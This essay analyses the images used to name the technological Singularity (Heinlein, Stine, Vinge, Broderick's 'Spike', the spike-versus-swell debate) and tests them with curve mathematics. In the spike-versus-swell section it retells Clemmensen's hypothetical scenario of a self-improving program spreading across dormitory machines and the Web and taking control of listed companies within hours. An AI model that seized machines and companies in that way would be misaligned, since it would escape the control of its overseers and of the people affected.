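# Spike, step function and wall: the images used to name a sudden rise in technological progress

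## What was "the Singularity" meant to name, and which curves were drawn for it?

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical future point at which technology creates an intelligence greater than human, after which progress would be much faster and go in directions that people today could not foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave it that name in the early 1980s. Others who expected the same event, or something like it, called it the Spike, a step function, a wall, a surge or a takeoff, and in the 1990s a small group of futurists argued over which word was right.

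Nobody had seen the predicted rise. People had only a graph of some measure of technology against time, with a line that ran nearly flat for centuries and turned steep near the present. Most of the names describe a shape the line might take in the future, so anyone who picks a name also makes a claim about a period for which there are no data. To keep these claims apart, it helps to distinguish the *level*, which is how much technology there is at a given time, from the *rate*, which is how fast that amount is changing. On a car journey, the level would be the distance covered and the rate would be the speed. Technological progress can slow down for decades while the amount of technology grows every year, just as a driver who brakes still gets further from home.

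### Heinlein's four lines

The curves are older than the term "Singularity". "Where To?", an article by the novelist Robert Heinlein about life in the year 2000, appeared in the science fiction magazine *Galaxy* in February 1952 and included a graph. Its solid line, which Heinlein called the "curve of human achievement", rose through the previous century. The line stood for many things at once, including the use of power, the speed of transport, the number of scientists and technicians, the miles an average person travelled in a year, and advances in mathematics. From the present, Heinlein drew four dotted lines into the future.

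Heinlein's curves differ in the rate of progress they predict, but none of them falls. One goes flat immediately, and he illustrated it with the story of a patent official who resigned a century earlier because everything had already been invented. Another bends gradually into diminishing returns. A third continues in a straight line at the current slope, which he thought only very daring people were willing to predict. Heinlein himself favoured the curve that keeps getting steeper forever, because he saw no reason, "mathematical, scientific, or historical", to expect anything else.

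He also estimated that the next fifty years would bring changes at least eight times as great as the last fifty. If growth proceeds by steady doubling, an eightfold increase means three doublings, or one about every seventeen years.

It is unclear what the curve's doublings measure. Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!*, a magazine's look back at the article, notes that the graph has no numbers. It judges Heinlein almost entirely right about what would not arrive by 2000, such as time travel and travel faster than light. It finds him far off on most of what he expected, including residence on the Moon, a cure for cancer and intelligent life on Mars, though he did foresee a telephone small enough for a handbag. These results don't really test the curve, because nobody can say how many units of achievement an invention such as the pocket telephone represents.

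A blog post on the article, Observational Epidemiology's *We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018), raises a more damaging objection. It takes the graph to begin in 1900, at the end of a great burst of invention, and argues that a curve starting twenty years earlier would have looked quite different. It attributes the steepness of the 1950s to several technologies that happened to be advancing rapidly at the same time. This seems right as far as it goes, since a well-placed starting point is enough to make an uneven record look like a smooth acceleration.

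### Five curves and their formulas

Heinlein's "increasing steepness" fits more than one curve, and their outcomes differ greatly. In the formulas below, x is the level and t is time.

- An exponential curve has a constant doubling time d: x = x₀ · 2^(t/d), where x₀ is the level at the start. The rate is always the same fraction of the level. Both grow for ever, but the line never becomes vertical and no date on it is special.
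- A hyperbolic curve has a doubling time that keeps shrinking: x = C/(T − t), where C sets the scale. As t approaches the date T, the level grows without limit. That date is the curve's vertical asymptote. Forty years before T the next doubling takes twenty years, the one after it ten, the one after that five.
- A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K: x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where r sets the steepness. The rate peaks at the midpoint m, when the level is half of K, and then sinks towards zero while the level creeps on upwards.
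- A step function jumps from one flat level to a higher one: x = a before the date s, and x = b from then on. The rate is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has no finite value.
- A spike, in the engineer's sense of a pulse, goes up and comes down again: x = a + h · e^(−((t − s)/w)²), where h is the height and w sets the width. The rate turns negative after the peak at s, and the level ends up back where it began.

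People often confuse exponential curves with hyperbolic ones. *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, a blog post that objects to Vinge's term, illustrates a mathematical singularity with 1/x, which is undefined at zero, but wrongly says that 1/x increases "exponentially" as x approaches zero. The function 1/x is a hyperbola, and an exponential function has no point where it is undefined. Someone who expects exponential progress has therefore not predicted a mathematical singularity, however short the doubling time.

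Exponentials and S-curves are easy to confuse because they begin as practically the same line. When an S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its start is only about 11 per cent higher. At half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high, but by then the S-curve has begun to bend. Platt (1965) compared many indices of technical achievement, which had been shooting up, to a colony of bacteria in which every cell divides in each generation. Such a colony slows down as it uses up its food. Early measurements do little to fix the ceiling, so estimating it requires knowing something about what limits the growth.

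### Stine's asymptotes

G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer turned research manager, took the hyperbolic reading further than anyone before him. His essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" appeared in May 1961, and an excerpt from it, Stine's *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (online copy of 2011), illustrates the method with speed. A man could run at 10 miles per hour in 30,000 BC and ride a horse at 30 in about 2000 BC. Trains went from 10 miles per hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes began at 30 in 1903 and passed the speed of sound in 1947, and rockets followed. Each device's speed rose sharply and levelled off at its practical limit, and then a new device built on a new idea took over. The curve drawn across the tops of these S-curves grew steadily steeper.

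Stine had some reason to trust the speed curve. Officers at the US Air Force's research office had drawn it in 1953 and used it to predict that something would reach orbital velocity in late 1957. Sputnik did so that October.

He then tried the curve on different kinds of graph paper. On ordinary paper it looked exponential. On semi-log paper, where equal vertical distances stand for equal multiplications, a true exponential is a straight line, but the speed curve still bent upwards. It bent upwards even when he put time on a reversed logarithmic scale, which counts down to an end date and straightens out a hyperbola. Extended forward, the curve showed crewed vehicles reaching "near-infinite speeds" by 1982, and Stine worried that this date might be too cautious. He wrote that all the other trend curves would go vertical before 2000. By 1981, he predicted, a single person would command as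 much energy as the sun puts out, and anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents.

Stine admitted that he had no idea how any vehicle would reach such speeds. He concluded from the curve alone that a major breakthrough must be on its way, probably within a few years. But the overall curve rose because inventors kept supplying a new device whenever an old one reached its limit. It summarizes inventions already made, and its past steepness does not guarantee another. Physicists had also known for half a century that nothing can travel faster than light, and Heinlein had put faster-than-light travel on his list of things not to expect.

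Some of the people who later argued about the Singularity knew Stine's essay well from the Extropians email list. The list was run by a group of transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to take humans past their biological limits. Contributors included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who preferred to call the event "the Spike".

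In *PREDICTION*, a post to the list, Sullivan (1996) compared Stine's forecasts with what had happened. Nobody commanded the power of the sun, and population growth, which Stine had expected to fill the planet, had levelled off in many countries and turned negative in some. Sullivan still found many of the key ideas behind the Singularity in Stine's essay, credited Stine with foreseeing the exponential rise of computing power, and recommended the essay above all to anyone inclined to attach dates to predictions. When the subject came up again the following year, Sullivan quoted Finney on human speed: "Instead we saw a levelling off of the rate of progress." Strictly, speed levelled off and the rate of progress fell towards zero, a distinction that even careful writers sometimes miss.

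### Vinge's reasons for the word

Vinge said in a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, that he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He used the word in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was thinking partly of his own work as a novelist, and complained that a writer setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

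His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) turned this into a plot. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) recounts that the novel's characters come out of a period sealed off from time to find everyone else gone. From the traces, they work out that inventions that used to take years had been arriving within months, and then within days, until the record stops. Intervals that shrink like this are characteristic of a hyperbolic curve. If every invention takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of them fits into a finite span, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. The characters, however, explain the Singularity without mentioning infinity, as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

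The fullest statement is a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993, which circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). Vinge argued that when minds greater than human drive progress, it will speed up, and that this progress will include creating even greater minds in even less time. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that science fiction writers already faced "an opaque wall across the future". He also named his forerunners. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled John von Neumann describing accelerating progress as an approach to "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, though Vinge thought this referred to ordinary technology. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design even better machines,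 and had called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge gave two reasons for choosing the word "singularity", most plainly in replies to critics in 1998 and in a set of lecture slides. The first comes from mathematical modelling, where, as Vinge put it, a singularity is a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and something more complicated has to replace it. The second comes from physics. In the slides, Vinge (2005) describes a place where the rules change profoundly and where what lies beyond is harder to know than what came before. Physicists treat black holes in a similar way. Einstein-Online's dictionary entry *singularity* calls the occurrence of singularities a failure of general relativity and a strong sign that the theory is incomplete. In both analogies the forecaster's model breaks down, so Vinge's term marks how far ahead people can usefully predict and doesn't specify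 how high the curve rises.

Many readers took the name to mean that progress would become infinite. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* (2023) begins with a graphed equation that veers off towards infinity. Vinge conceded in 1998 that this suggestion was probably the name's greatest weakness, and said that he had never meant it. He agreed with the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who had brought up a "resistive term", meaning anything that resists growth more strongly as growth proceeds. On a hyperbolic curve, the rate of growth is proportional to the square of the level, kx². If a resistance of cx³ is subtracted from that rate, the level settles at k/c instead of running to infinity, however small c is. Vinge's own wording had not helped, since the 1993 paper refers to an "exponential runaway", and an exponential has no singularity.

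Other writers kept the word but used it only for the rate of technological change, leaving out superhuman minds. In Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, the Singularity arrives when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people.

To clarify the idea, Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment, got thirteen replies, and opened the discussion to the Extropians list for two weeks in September. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, made two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the progress that follows from it would be harder to understand than any in the past. Neither claim involves a curve. Vinge treated the speed of the change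 as a separate matter, distinguishing a "hard takeoff", over in perhaps less than a hundred hours, from a "soft" one spread over years. Asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large systems. In 1993 he had written that if superhuman intelligence was not reached, the curves for computer hardware would begin to level off.

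## Why did Damien Broderick call it "the Spike"?

Damien Broderick sketched the progress of several technologies over thousands of years. Each line stayed fairly flat until a few centuries or even a few decades ago, then rose sharply. The result looked to him like a spike, so from 1996 he used that name for the event Vinge called the Singularity. Vinge defended his own term in 1998 without drawing a curve.

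### A title for a popular book

Broderick announced the name during a discussion about publicity. In *Extropian Form Letter*, sent on 30 November, Yudkowsky (1996) asked the Extropians list to help him outline a pamphlet introducing "the untutored" to the Singularity. He thought the idea would spread faster than the rest of the Extropians' philosophy because it was smaller and easier to remember. His outline had fifteen points, from the doubling of computer power to the announcement that history was about to end.

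When another member raised doubts about the content, Yudkowsky replied with some impatience that he wanted to package the idea and didn't want to debate it. He noted next to the point defining "Singularity" that a snappy name helps an idea spread.

Broderick replied to the list the next day that he was halfway through a book on the Singularity called *The Spike*. He still often used Vinge's term, but he thought his own was shorter and easier to grasp for people without a background in physics or mathematics. He and his publisher hoped for a huge audience, and he thought the new word might catch on along with the book. At that point he had no new theory to go with it.

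Reed Books published Broderick's *The spike* (1997) in Victoria, Australia, with the subtitle "Accelerating into the unimaginable future". Yudkowsky had read it by August. In *Review of "The Spike"* (1997), he called it a fine book but wrong, which he thought was the most anyone could hope for on such a subject. He also called the event "the Spike", and asked how people in the United States could get a copy.

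The wider public was slower to respond. In *THE SPIKE reviewed*, Broderick (1997) reported in November that he had given many good radio interviews but had seen surprisingly few print reviews. He considered two of them venomous, including one by a former chairman of Australia's Commission for the Future. The Melbourne newspaper *The Age* had just printed a kinder one.

Tor Books published a revised American edition of Broderick's *The Spike* in 2001. The publisher's page for the book quotes a magazine reviewer who explains the title as Broderick meant it, as a line on a graph of scientific progress that suddenly juts upward. Other writers used the word differently. Publishers Weekly wrote that the rate of scientific change had "spiked" over the past 500 years, whereas Broderick expected his spike between about 2030 and 2050. In *The end of the world (as we know it)*, published in the *Sydney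 Morning Herald*, Eckersley (2001) treated the spike as a sharp object, asking whether humanity was about to be impaled on the spikes of technological change and population growth.

### Three reasons, and Broderick's doubts about them

In March 2002 a list member called Dwayne asked Broderick why he didn't say "the singularity" like everyone else, unless he just wanted to coin a word. Broderick (2002), in *Singularity/Spike/whatever*, gave the three reasons he had had in 1996:

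- People remember and repeat short words more easily than long ones, and "spike" has one syllable where "singularity" has five.
- "Singularity" conveys nothing directly to anyone outside mathematics and physics.
- A spike is "graphically direct", although he admitted that it still needs some explaining.

Broderick then gave two reasons to doubt his choice. The new name might seem disrespectful to Vinge and to people such as Yudkowsky who had been discussing the Singularity for years. Short, plain words also might not win. Heinlein and others in the 1940s had expected people to cook with "radar ovens", but the name that caught on was "microwave ovens". People also called their typing machines "word processors" when they could have called them "screens", "mills" or "texters".

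These examples count against the argument about length, though less than Broderick allowed. "Microwave oven" is a syllable longer than "radar oven" and still became the usual name, but people soon shortened it to "microwave", which is harder to do with "singularity".

Dwayne's answer bears on the argument from familiarity. He pointed out that few names describe what a thing does, citing cars and planes. He also found that he had to translate "the spike" back into "the singularity" each time he came to it in Broderick's book. The new term slightly slows a reader who already knows the established one. Broderick was writing for people who knew neither, and he may well have been right about them. But he offered no evidence about such readers in 1996 or 2002, and he stated the claim as a belief when he first made it.

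The remaining explanation is the graph. Broderick had acknowledged the year before that the image had apparently struck other people earlier, but he chose to make it the name of the event and the title of a book. In the opening chapter of the American edition, reproduced on the bookseller ValoreBooks' site as *The Headlong Rush of Time*, he calls Vinge's phrase "something of a mouthful" and introduces the Spike as an upward jab on the chart of change. He then describes an exponential curve that rises about a thousandfold after ten doublings, with a millionfold jump following "a short time later".

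That last phrase is misleading. Going from a thousand to a million takes ten more doublings, the same as going from one to a thousand. The chapter also describes history's trajectory as going "straight up" at some time between 2030 and 2100, which an exponential never does. Broderick was describing how the curve looks on a page, where the rise seems much more abrupt than the arithmetic implies. Elsewhere in the book, he calls the extension of a current curve into the future "guesswork and faith" (Broderick 2001, *Excerpts from The Spike*). On a ten-point scale of "bogosity", with the flat Earth at ten, he provisionally gives the supposed climb towards the Singularity a five.

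### The swell

By 1998 some members of the Extropians list were using "spike" for something narrower than Broderick's event. Dan Clemmensen, whom Broderick's book introduces as a systems expert, expected one person with the right software to set off the whole transformation almost at once. In his scenario, which the book quotes, a student at MIT connects a program that helps people make decisions to a store of knowledge about software at two in the morning. He uses the combination to improve itself, then to improve the computer's operating system, then to take over the other machines in the dormitory. By six he is running on the entire Web, and by the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

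Anders Sandberg, then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, expected a "swell". Clemmensen summarized the difference between them in May 1998, and Sandberg agreed it was a good summary.

| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or a few at most | Much of the research community, perhaps society as a whole |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
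| Superintelligences afterwards | One, which might include humans | Probably many |

Clemmensen and Sandberg agreed that people working together with computers would probably get there first. They disagreed about what would happen after someone found a technique that made such a partnership more intelligent. Clemmensen thought the improved partnership would quickly find the next technique, which would lead to another. Sandberg thought it would run into a bottleneck in some other field. A system that designs software might improve fast until it was limited by the way humans communicate with it, and getting past that would take advances in a different speciality. He compared the problem to making a car, which nobody can do from scratch because the knowledge of mining, refining, metalworking, electronics and much else is spread over thousands of people. New hardware also takes time to build,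 mistakes are costly, and researchers sleep a third of the time. He expected the process to be very fast by historical standards but still take a few years.

Suppose the first technique takes a year to find and doubles the speed of research. If every later technique is just as hard to find and doubles the speed again, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and an endless series of them fits into two years. If each is instead three times as hard to find as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so the intervals get longer even though research keeps speeding up. Clemmensen's argument depends on difficulty rising more slowly than ability. Sandberg's bottlenecks are reasons to expect difficulty to rise faster than ability, at least some of the time.

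Sandberg likewise argued that a spike requires a technique that raises general intelligence, so that whoever has it can learn any new field quickly. He expected techniques that mostly strengthened particular skills. If a hardware problem called for nanotechnology, bringing in trained nanotechnologists and giving them the improved tools would probably be quicker than learning the subject.

Clemmensen conceded that the historical evidence favored the swell. Movable type, the computer and the graphical user interface had all amplified human intelligence without setting off a runaway. He answered that a spike can happen only once, so its absence from the past proves nothing. This is fair, but it means that the past can't support him either, and the case for a spike rests entirely on the claim that some future technique will differ in kind from all earlier ones. Robin Hanson was unpersuaded. Computers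 had been joining the internet for years without any visible takeoff, and Broderick's book reports that Hanson dismissed the scenario as wishful thinking.

Clemmensen had also predicted that his superintelligence would emerge from the internet before 1 May 2006. He later decided that nobody should believe such forecasts, including his own, because when technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change needed comes in the last year. Broderick found this argument persuasive, though he called the date preposterous. For a plain exponential, the claim about the last year is true only if the doubling time is under a year. With a doubling every eighteen months, the last year contributes about 37 per cent of the final level.

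In *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) objected to how his word was being used, saying he had meant it only as a quick, "media-memorable" synonym for Vinge's term. He thought the essential claim was that exponential change creates a horizon beyond which nobody can usefully speculate. He didn't expect the rupture to happen overnight, or even within a year. He wrote that nobody could tell from the present whether the change ahead was a gradual swell or a vertical spike, and he hoped to live long enough "for the swell to carry me up the spike".

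Sandberg was reluctant to give up the word "spike". He replied that it worked well as the opposite of "swell", and he thought the list's discussion of the two might be older than the book. The discussion was about how fast the change would go and whether it would feed on itself, not prediction horizons. Clemmensen apologised and said he should return to "phase change", his earlier name for the near-instant scenario. He took the name from the behaviour of very cold water, which can stay liquid until a single seed crystal makes it all freeze.

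"Phase change" was the better name for what Clemmensen meant, since it implies both suddenness and a single trigger. That same year, Vinge was distinguishing the two speeds as hard and soft takeoff. Broderick wanted a name that left the speed open, but most people would associate "spike" with a sudden jump, so it isn't surprising that his friends on the list used it that way.

### Fifty years and five thousand

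The argument came up again in February 2001, when list members were discussing whether anyone could already claim to be "posthuman", meaning so altered by technology that they were no longer human. One held that, by definition, posthumans could not exist before the Singularity. Max More (2001) disagreed in *The non-existence of posthumans*. He was president of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, and called himself "something of a Singularity skeptic", depending on the definition. He expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike". People would become posthuman at some stage of the swell, once they had made their genes irrelevant to how they functioned and rebuilt the way they thought, so no single date would separate humans from posthumans.

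Broderick (2001), in *That swell spike*, replied that this was a matter of perspective, since the powerful swell people feel today is already a dramatic spike on a graph that goes back thousands of years. He took no position on how fast the end would come, because he didn't know how much the "balkiness of the world" would delay each round of improvements. He hoped it would feel like a swell that people could surf, but thought it would probably still look like a spike on any diagram covering more than a century. Sandberg had made a similar point in 1998, when he allowed that a broad movement involving thousands of people might look almost instantaneous from far enough away.

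You can try this by drawing a graph of a quantity that doubles every 25 years on a sheet of paper 20 centimetres wide, with the vertical scale set so that the line always ends 10 centimetres up.

Both drawings show the same growth rate. Over fifty years, the line starts 2.5 centimetres above the bottom, passes 5 centimetres halfway across and ends at 10, a gentle upward bend that "swell" describes well. Over five thousand years, the line stays within a tenth of a millimetre of the bottom for the first 19 centimetres, closer than a pencil could show. The same fifty years take up the last 2 millimetres of the page's width, where the line climbs from 2.5 to 10 centimetres.

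Broderick was right that one series can be both a swell and a spike, but his figure of a century is too general. An exponential always makes half its climb in its last doubling, so how sharp it looks depends on how the doubling time compares with the period the graph covers. Over a hundred years, a quantity that doubles every 25 years makes half its climb in the last 25, which is steep but hardly a spike. If it doubles every five years, half the climb comes in the last five.

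One of the book's own examples grew even faster. The largest prime number that computers had found was 79 digits long in 1951 and 378,632 in 1996, so its length doubled about every 3.7 years on average. That growth looks like a spike even on a fifty-year graph, yet few people noticed any upheaval.

Broderick also shows, perhaps without intending to, that the choice of what to measure matters as much as the choice of dates. Between January 1998 and June 1999, the largest known prime went from just over 900,000 digits to more than two million. He warns readers against the "boring" conclusion that the record had merely doubled. That conclusion is correct for the number of digits, but he also correctly calculates that the record's value had doubled every eleven seconds on average.

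Broderick's reply to More concedes a good deal. On the five-thousand-year page, a decade is 0.4 millimetres wide and a week is less than a thousandth of a millimetre, so Clemmensen's weeks and Sandberg's decade would both fit within the thickness of the line. Broderick could reconcile the spike with the swell only by choosing a scale that hides their disagreement. He can keep the name, but it no longer implies anything about how fast the change will be for those who live through it.

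The long graph also gives no reason to think that the present is special. If the quantity had always doubled every 25 years, someone in 1000 BC who graphed the previous five thousand years would have drawn exactly the same picture, with the spike in their own lifetime. Nothing real doubles every 25 years for five thousand years, since that would multiply it by about 10⁶⁰. In a more believable history, the quantity might have doubled every thousand years until 250 years ago and every 25 years since. On Broderick's kind of graph, this looks the same as steady doubling, because the two differ only where the line lies flat along the bottom.

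The difference is plain on semi-log paper, which Stine had used for his speed curve. The steady history is a straight line, and the other bends sharply upwards 250 years before the end. Broderick knew about such plots and used one for his primes. An engineer quoted on the website of the publisher Macmillan warns that they are biased too, because the straight line gives "a comfortable illusion of predictability", while ordinary axes make everything so far look like an insignificant prelude. The warning is reasonable when the line is extended into the future, but the semi-log plot is clearly better for checking whether growth sped up in the past, because a bend in it means that the doubling time has changed. Clemmensen's scenario would appear as a new and very sharp bend, and Sandberg's as a milder one.

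More continued to expect gradual change. In a 2002 dialogue with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he called what he expected a "surge", another word for a strong, fast rise that still takes time to pass. He was still writing on the theme in August 2025, when he published the essay "The Non-Singular Singularity" in *Extropic Thoughts*.

Hal Finney was less patient with the name. He answered Broderick's three reasons by writing, "I suppose a Spike by any other name would swell as steep," then added that to him a spike comes down as fast as it goes up.

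## Does a spike imply that progress will fall again?

On 30 March 2002, Finney objected that "spike" suggested to him a rapid rise and an equally rapid fall, as though someone had driven a metal spike through the curve from below. He thought the Singularity would look more like a step function or a vertical wall.

Broderick replied that audiences usually asked him the same thing, and he called it the term's "principal drawback". He agreed with Finney about the shape but doubted that anyone could sell the alternatives to the public. He thought "Wall" was "rather a bummer of a meme" and imagined a doorstep salesman offering "the wonderful, magical world of the coming Wall", a blank wall that nobody can see past. The householder tells him to go away and slams the door. For "Step Function", he imagined a caped showman announcing with a "tah rah!" that technology will rise in an inspiring Step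 Function around 2030. His young listener says "whaat?" and lapses into mutinous silence.

Both jokes are about publicity, and neither refutes Finney's point. Broderick chose "spike" partly because it was graphically direct, but the most direct reading of the picture includes a fall after the rise.

Two other members brought up that side within hours. Forrest Bishop, chairman of the Institute of Atomic-Scale Engineering, liked the word "spike" because it was direct and "implies the downside". He didn't explain whether he meant that the curve would come down or only that the event would be dangerous. Dwayne, whose question had started the exchange, thought the word might better fit the industrial revolution, which he described as a long stretch of nothing, then "kapow", radical technological change, over-extension and massive collapse. He admitted to being a pessimist. It had just occurred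 to him that the word suggested a rapid collapse soon after the rise, and he asked whether this bothered Broderick.

Three messages from one email list are weak evidence of how people understand a word, and Bishop's is ambiguous. Broderick's remark about his audiences is stronger evidence, because he had been promoting the book for years and had good reason to want them to understand the word differently.

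### A larger curve through many S-curves

In his serious answer to Finney, Broderick described a series of S-curves that each level off, and a "second order curve" that climbs through them all and runs off the top of the graph.

In his book, Broderick reports a similar argument from a lecture that Vinge gave to a computing society in San Diego in February 1995. Vinge accepted that exponential growth in any particular process must level off, but said that successful technologies are usually "a superposition of saturating curves", which take over from one another as the devices on Stine's speed curve did. On this basis, he expected the trends in computing to last another three decades. The number of internet nodes was then growing by 30 per cent a month, or about 23-fold a year. Such growth could not last long on a single curve, since at that rate five million machines would have become one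 for every person on Earth in a little over two years. Broderick (2012) still described the future as a series of S-curves, each replaced by another as it flattened.

To test the argument with numbers, suppose three technologies add to the same total, such as the world's computing power. Each follows an S-curve. Their ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000 units, and they reach half of those ceilings in years 5, 15 and 25 respectively. Each takes a little over four years to go from a tenth of its ceiling to nine-tenths.

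| Year | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 99.3 | 6.7 | 116 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 1,103 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,110 |

Over the first three readings, the total grows roughly tenfold per decade even though each technology levels off in turn, so Broderick is right that the larger curve can keep climbing. In the last decade, however, the total grows by less than 1 per cent because no fourth technology has arrived. If a fourth with a ceiling of 10,000 had arrived on time, the total in year 40 would have been about 11,000.

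Anyone watching only the total would get almost no warning. In year 25 the third technology is halfway up and growing at its fastest, and the total is 610. If the fourth were coming, it would have added less than half a unit to that by then.

The larger curve therefore depends on how often successors arrive and how much better they are. If the ceilings still rise tenfold but each wait is twice as long as the last (10 years, then 20, then 40), the total rises forever, but only as roughly the 3.3rd power of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run. If each wait is instead half as long as the last, and the S-curves speed up to match, infinitely many successors fit into twenty years and the total goes to infinity, as Stine's curve did. If a new technology comes every ten years but always has the same ceiling, the total rises in equal steps. All these futures are stacks of S-curves,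 so we can't predict which one will happen just from knowing that progress is such a stack.

None of them contains a fall, either. A sum of curves that never go down can't go down. One technology may shrink when a better one replaces it, as American railways did after motorways and airliners arrived, but by then the newer technology has raised the total. If Broderick's supply of successors fails, his curve levels off into a plateau.

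### Whether successors keep coming

In his own example of the prime numbers, a successor arrived in time. The supercomputer maker Cray Research set the 1996 record. The successor was the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a shared project that anyone with a computer could join. Someone estimated in 1997 that a prime of a million digits would be found within a decade, but the record passed two million digits only about two years later. Growth has since slowed. The record prime announced in October 2024 had about 41 million digits, so the length had doubled roughly every six years since 1999, compared with every 3.7 years before 1996.

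Human travel is a harder case for him. Finney, whom Sullivan quoted in October 1997, pointed out that extrapolating the records for human speed or altitude from about 1970 would have predicted people at Jupiter by 2000. No new technology replaced the rocket, and the records levelled off.

A record can't fall, since the fastest speed ever reached stays the same even if nobody travels that fast again. But what people do can decline. Apollo crews went nearly 400,000 kilometres from the Earth, and in the fifty years after the last of those flights, in December 1972, nobody went as far as 1,000 kilometres. Measured by distance from the Earth, crewed spaceflight was a spike in Finney's sense, with a rise and a fall of similar steepness.

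There are also general reasons to doubt that successors will always appear. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (The Smart Set, 2015), Michael Lind argues that each breakthrough is harder than the last. He says the steam engine was easier to invent than the internal combustion engine, which was "child's play" beside the nuclear reactor. He cites the economist Robert Gordon, who thinks productivity growth is slowing or will slow, and the historian Vaclav Smil, who thinks the nineteenth century produced more fundamental innovations than any other period. This is Sandberg's point about difficulty, applied to technology as a whole. But three machines don't establish a trend, and later inventors have had better tools and far more colleagues, so we can't tell from rising difficulty alone whether the next technology will be late.

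The best reason to expect that progress won't fall again after a spike is Clemmensen's runaway, in which each improvement soon leads to the next. He described progress before the runaway as exponential growth with a boost at each major invention, but only as an analogy, "not as a rigorous or even a non-rigorous mathematical model".

If Clemmensen is right, successors will be plentiful once superhuman intelligence exists. But that doesn't help Broderick explain why the curve should reach that point. Until then, human inventors have to produce the successors, as they did on Stine's curve.

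The science fiction writer Terry Bisson thought that progress had already levelled off. In an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine, he declared that the Singularity had happened and people had missed it. He wrote that his mother's generation was born into a world of firelight and horse-drawn transport, and died in one connected by electronics, where any two cities were no more than a long day's journey apart. His own generation would die in the world it was born into. The curve that seems so steep, he wrote, "has already formed its S". This view flatly contradicts Broderick's forecast, but it still leaves technology at the highest level it has ever reached.

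### How a rise can cause a fall

"Spike" is an apt name only if the steep rise itself causes the fall. Progress can also fall for reasons unrelated to how it rose. Crews stopped going to the Moon because the US government stopped paying for it. In *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge put a devastating plague war at the turn of the millennium to hold progress back, and his Singularity still came shortly after 2210. A war like that could also interrupt steady progress or a plateau.

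Ecologists call this overshoot and collapse, and Vinge had raised it in the same 1995 lecture. In Broderick's account, exponential growth often ends in catastrophe, as when animals breed so fast that the land can't feed them. Vinge hoped humanity would escape this. In his stock answer to audiences, Broderick used the S-curves from that argument and said "Who can say" about whether the larger curve would come down again.

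The limit takes effect later in overshoot than on an S-curve, where growth slows as it approaches the ceiling and never passes it. For example, an island whose plants grow 100 units of food a year can indefinitely feed 100 animals that each eat one unit a year. If the herd followed an S-curve, it would level off at 100. But the island also has 1,000 units of old growth, built up before the herd arrived, and the herd doubles every year for as long as it has enough to eat.

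When there are 100 animals, they eat exactly what grows. A year later there are 200, and they take 100 units from the store. The next year 400 animals take 300 more, which leaves 600. The year after that there are 800 animals and only 700 units of food, counting that year's growth, so 100 animals starve and the store is empty. The remaining 700 have only 100 units the following year, and 600 of them die. If grazing has damaged the ground so badly that it now grows only 20 units a year, the herd shrinks to 20, far below the 100 the island could once feed indefinitely.

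The store hid the limit for three years, and in that time the herd doubled three times and reached eight times what the land could support. In general, if growth has a doubling time of d years and a limit takes L years to take effect, the overshoot is a factor of 2^(L/d). With a ten-year delay, something that doubles every 25 years exceeds the limit by about a third, while something that doubles every year reaches about a thousand times the limit. So anyone who expects a very steep rise has more reason than others to worry about a crash, if the growth draws on a store and the warning comes late.

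That condition matters because the animals got into trouble by living partly on a stock of food that had built up over time. A chip maker who reaches the smallest workable transistor stops getting smaller ones, but hasn't used up anything the existing chips need.

### The world model

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, applied this reasoning to humanity. It used a computer model called World3, which links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the "standard run", people carry on much as before. Industry grows and uses up the resources that are cheapest to extract. It then must spend more and more of its capital on the rest, until too little remains to replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output falls, and farming suffers because it has come to depend on industrial products such as fertiliser. Population falls last, as food and medical care run short.

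Andrew Curry, writing for Resilience in May 2025, dates the start of the decline to the mid-2020s for industrial output and the mid-2030s for population. Several researchers have checked the model against events. Graham Turner found that the data most closely matched a scenario that ends in collapse. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* compared newer figures with four scenarios. In the two that fitted best, output stops growing within about a decade and then declines, but only one ends in collapse.

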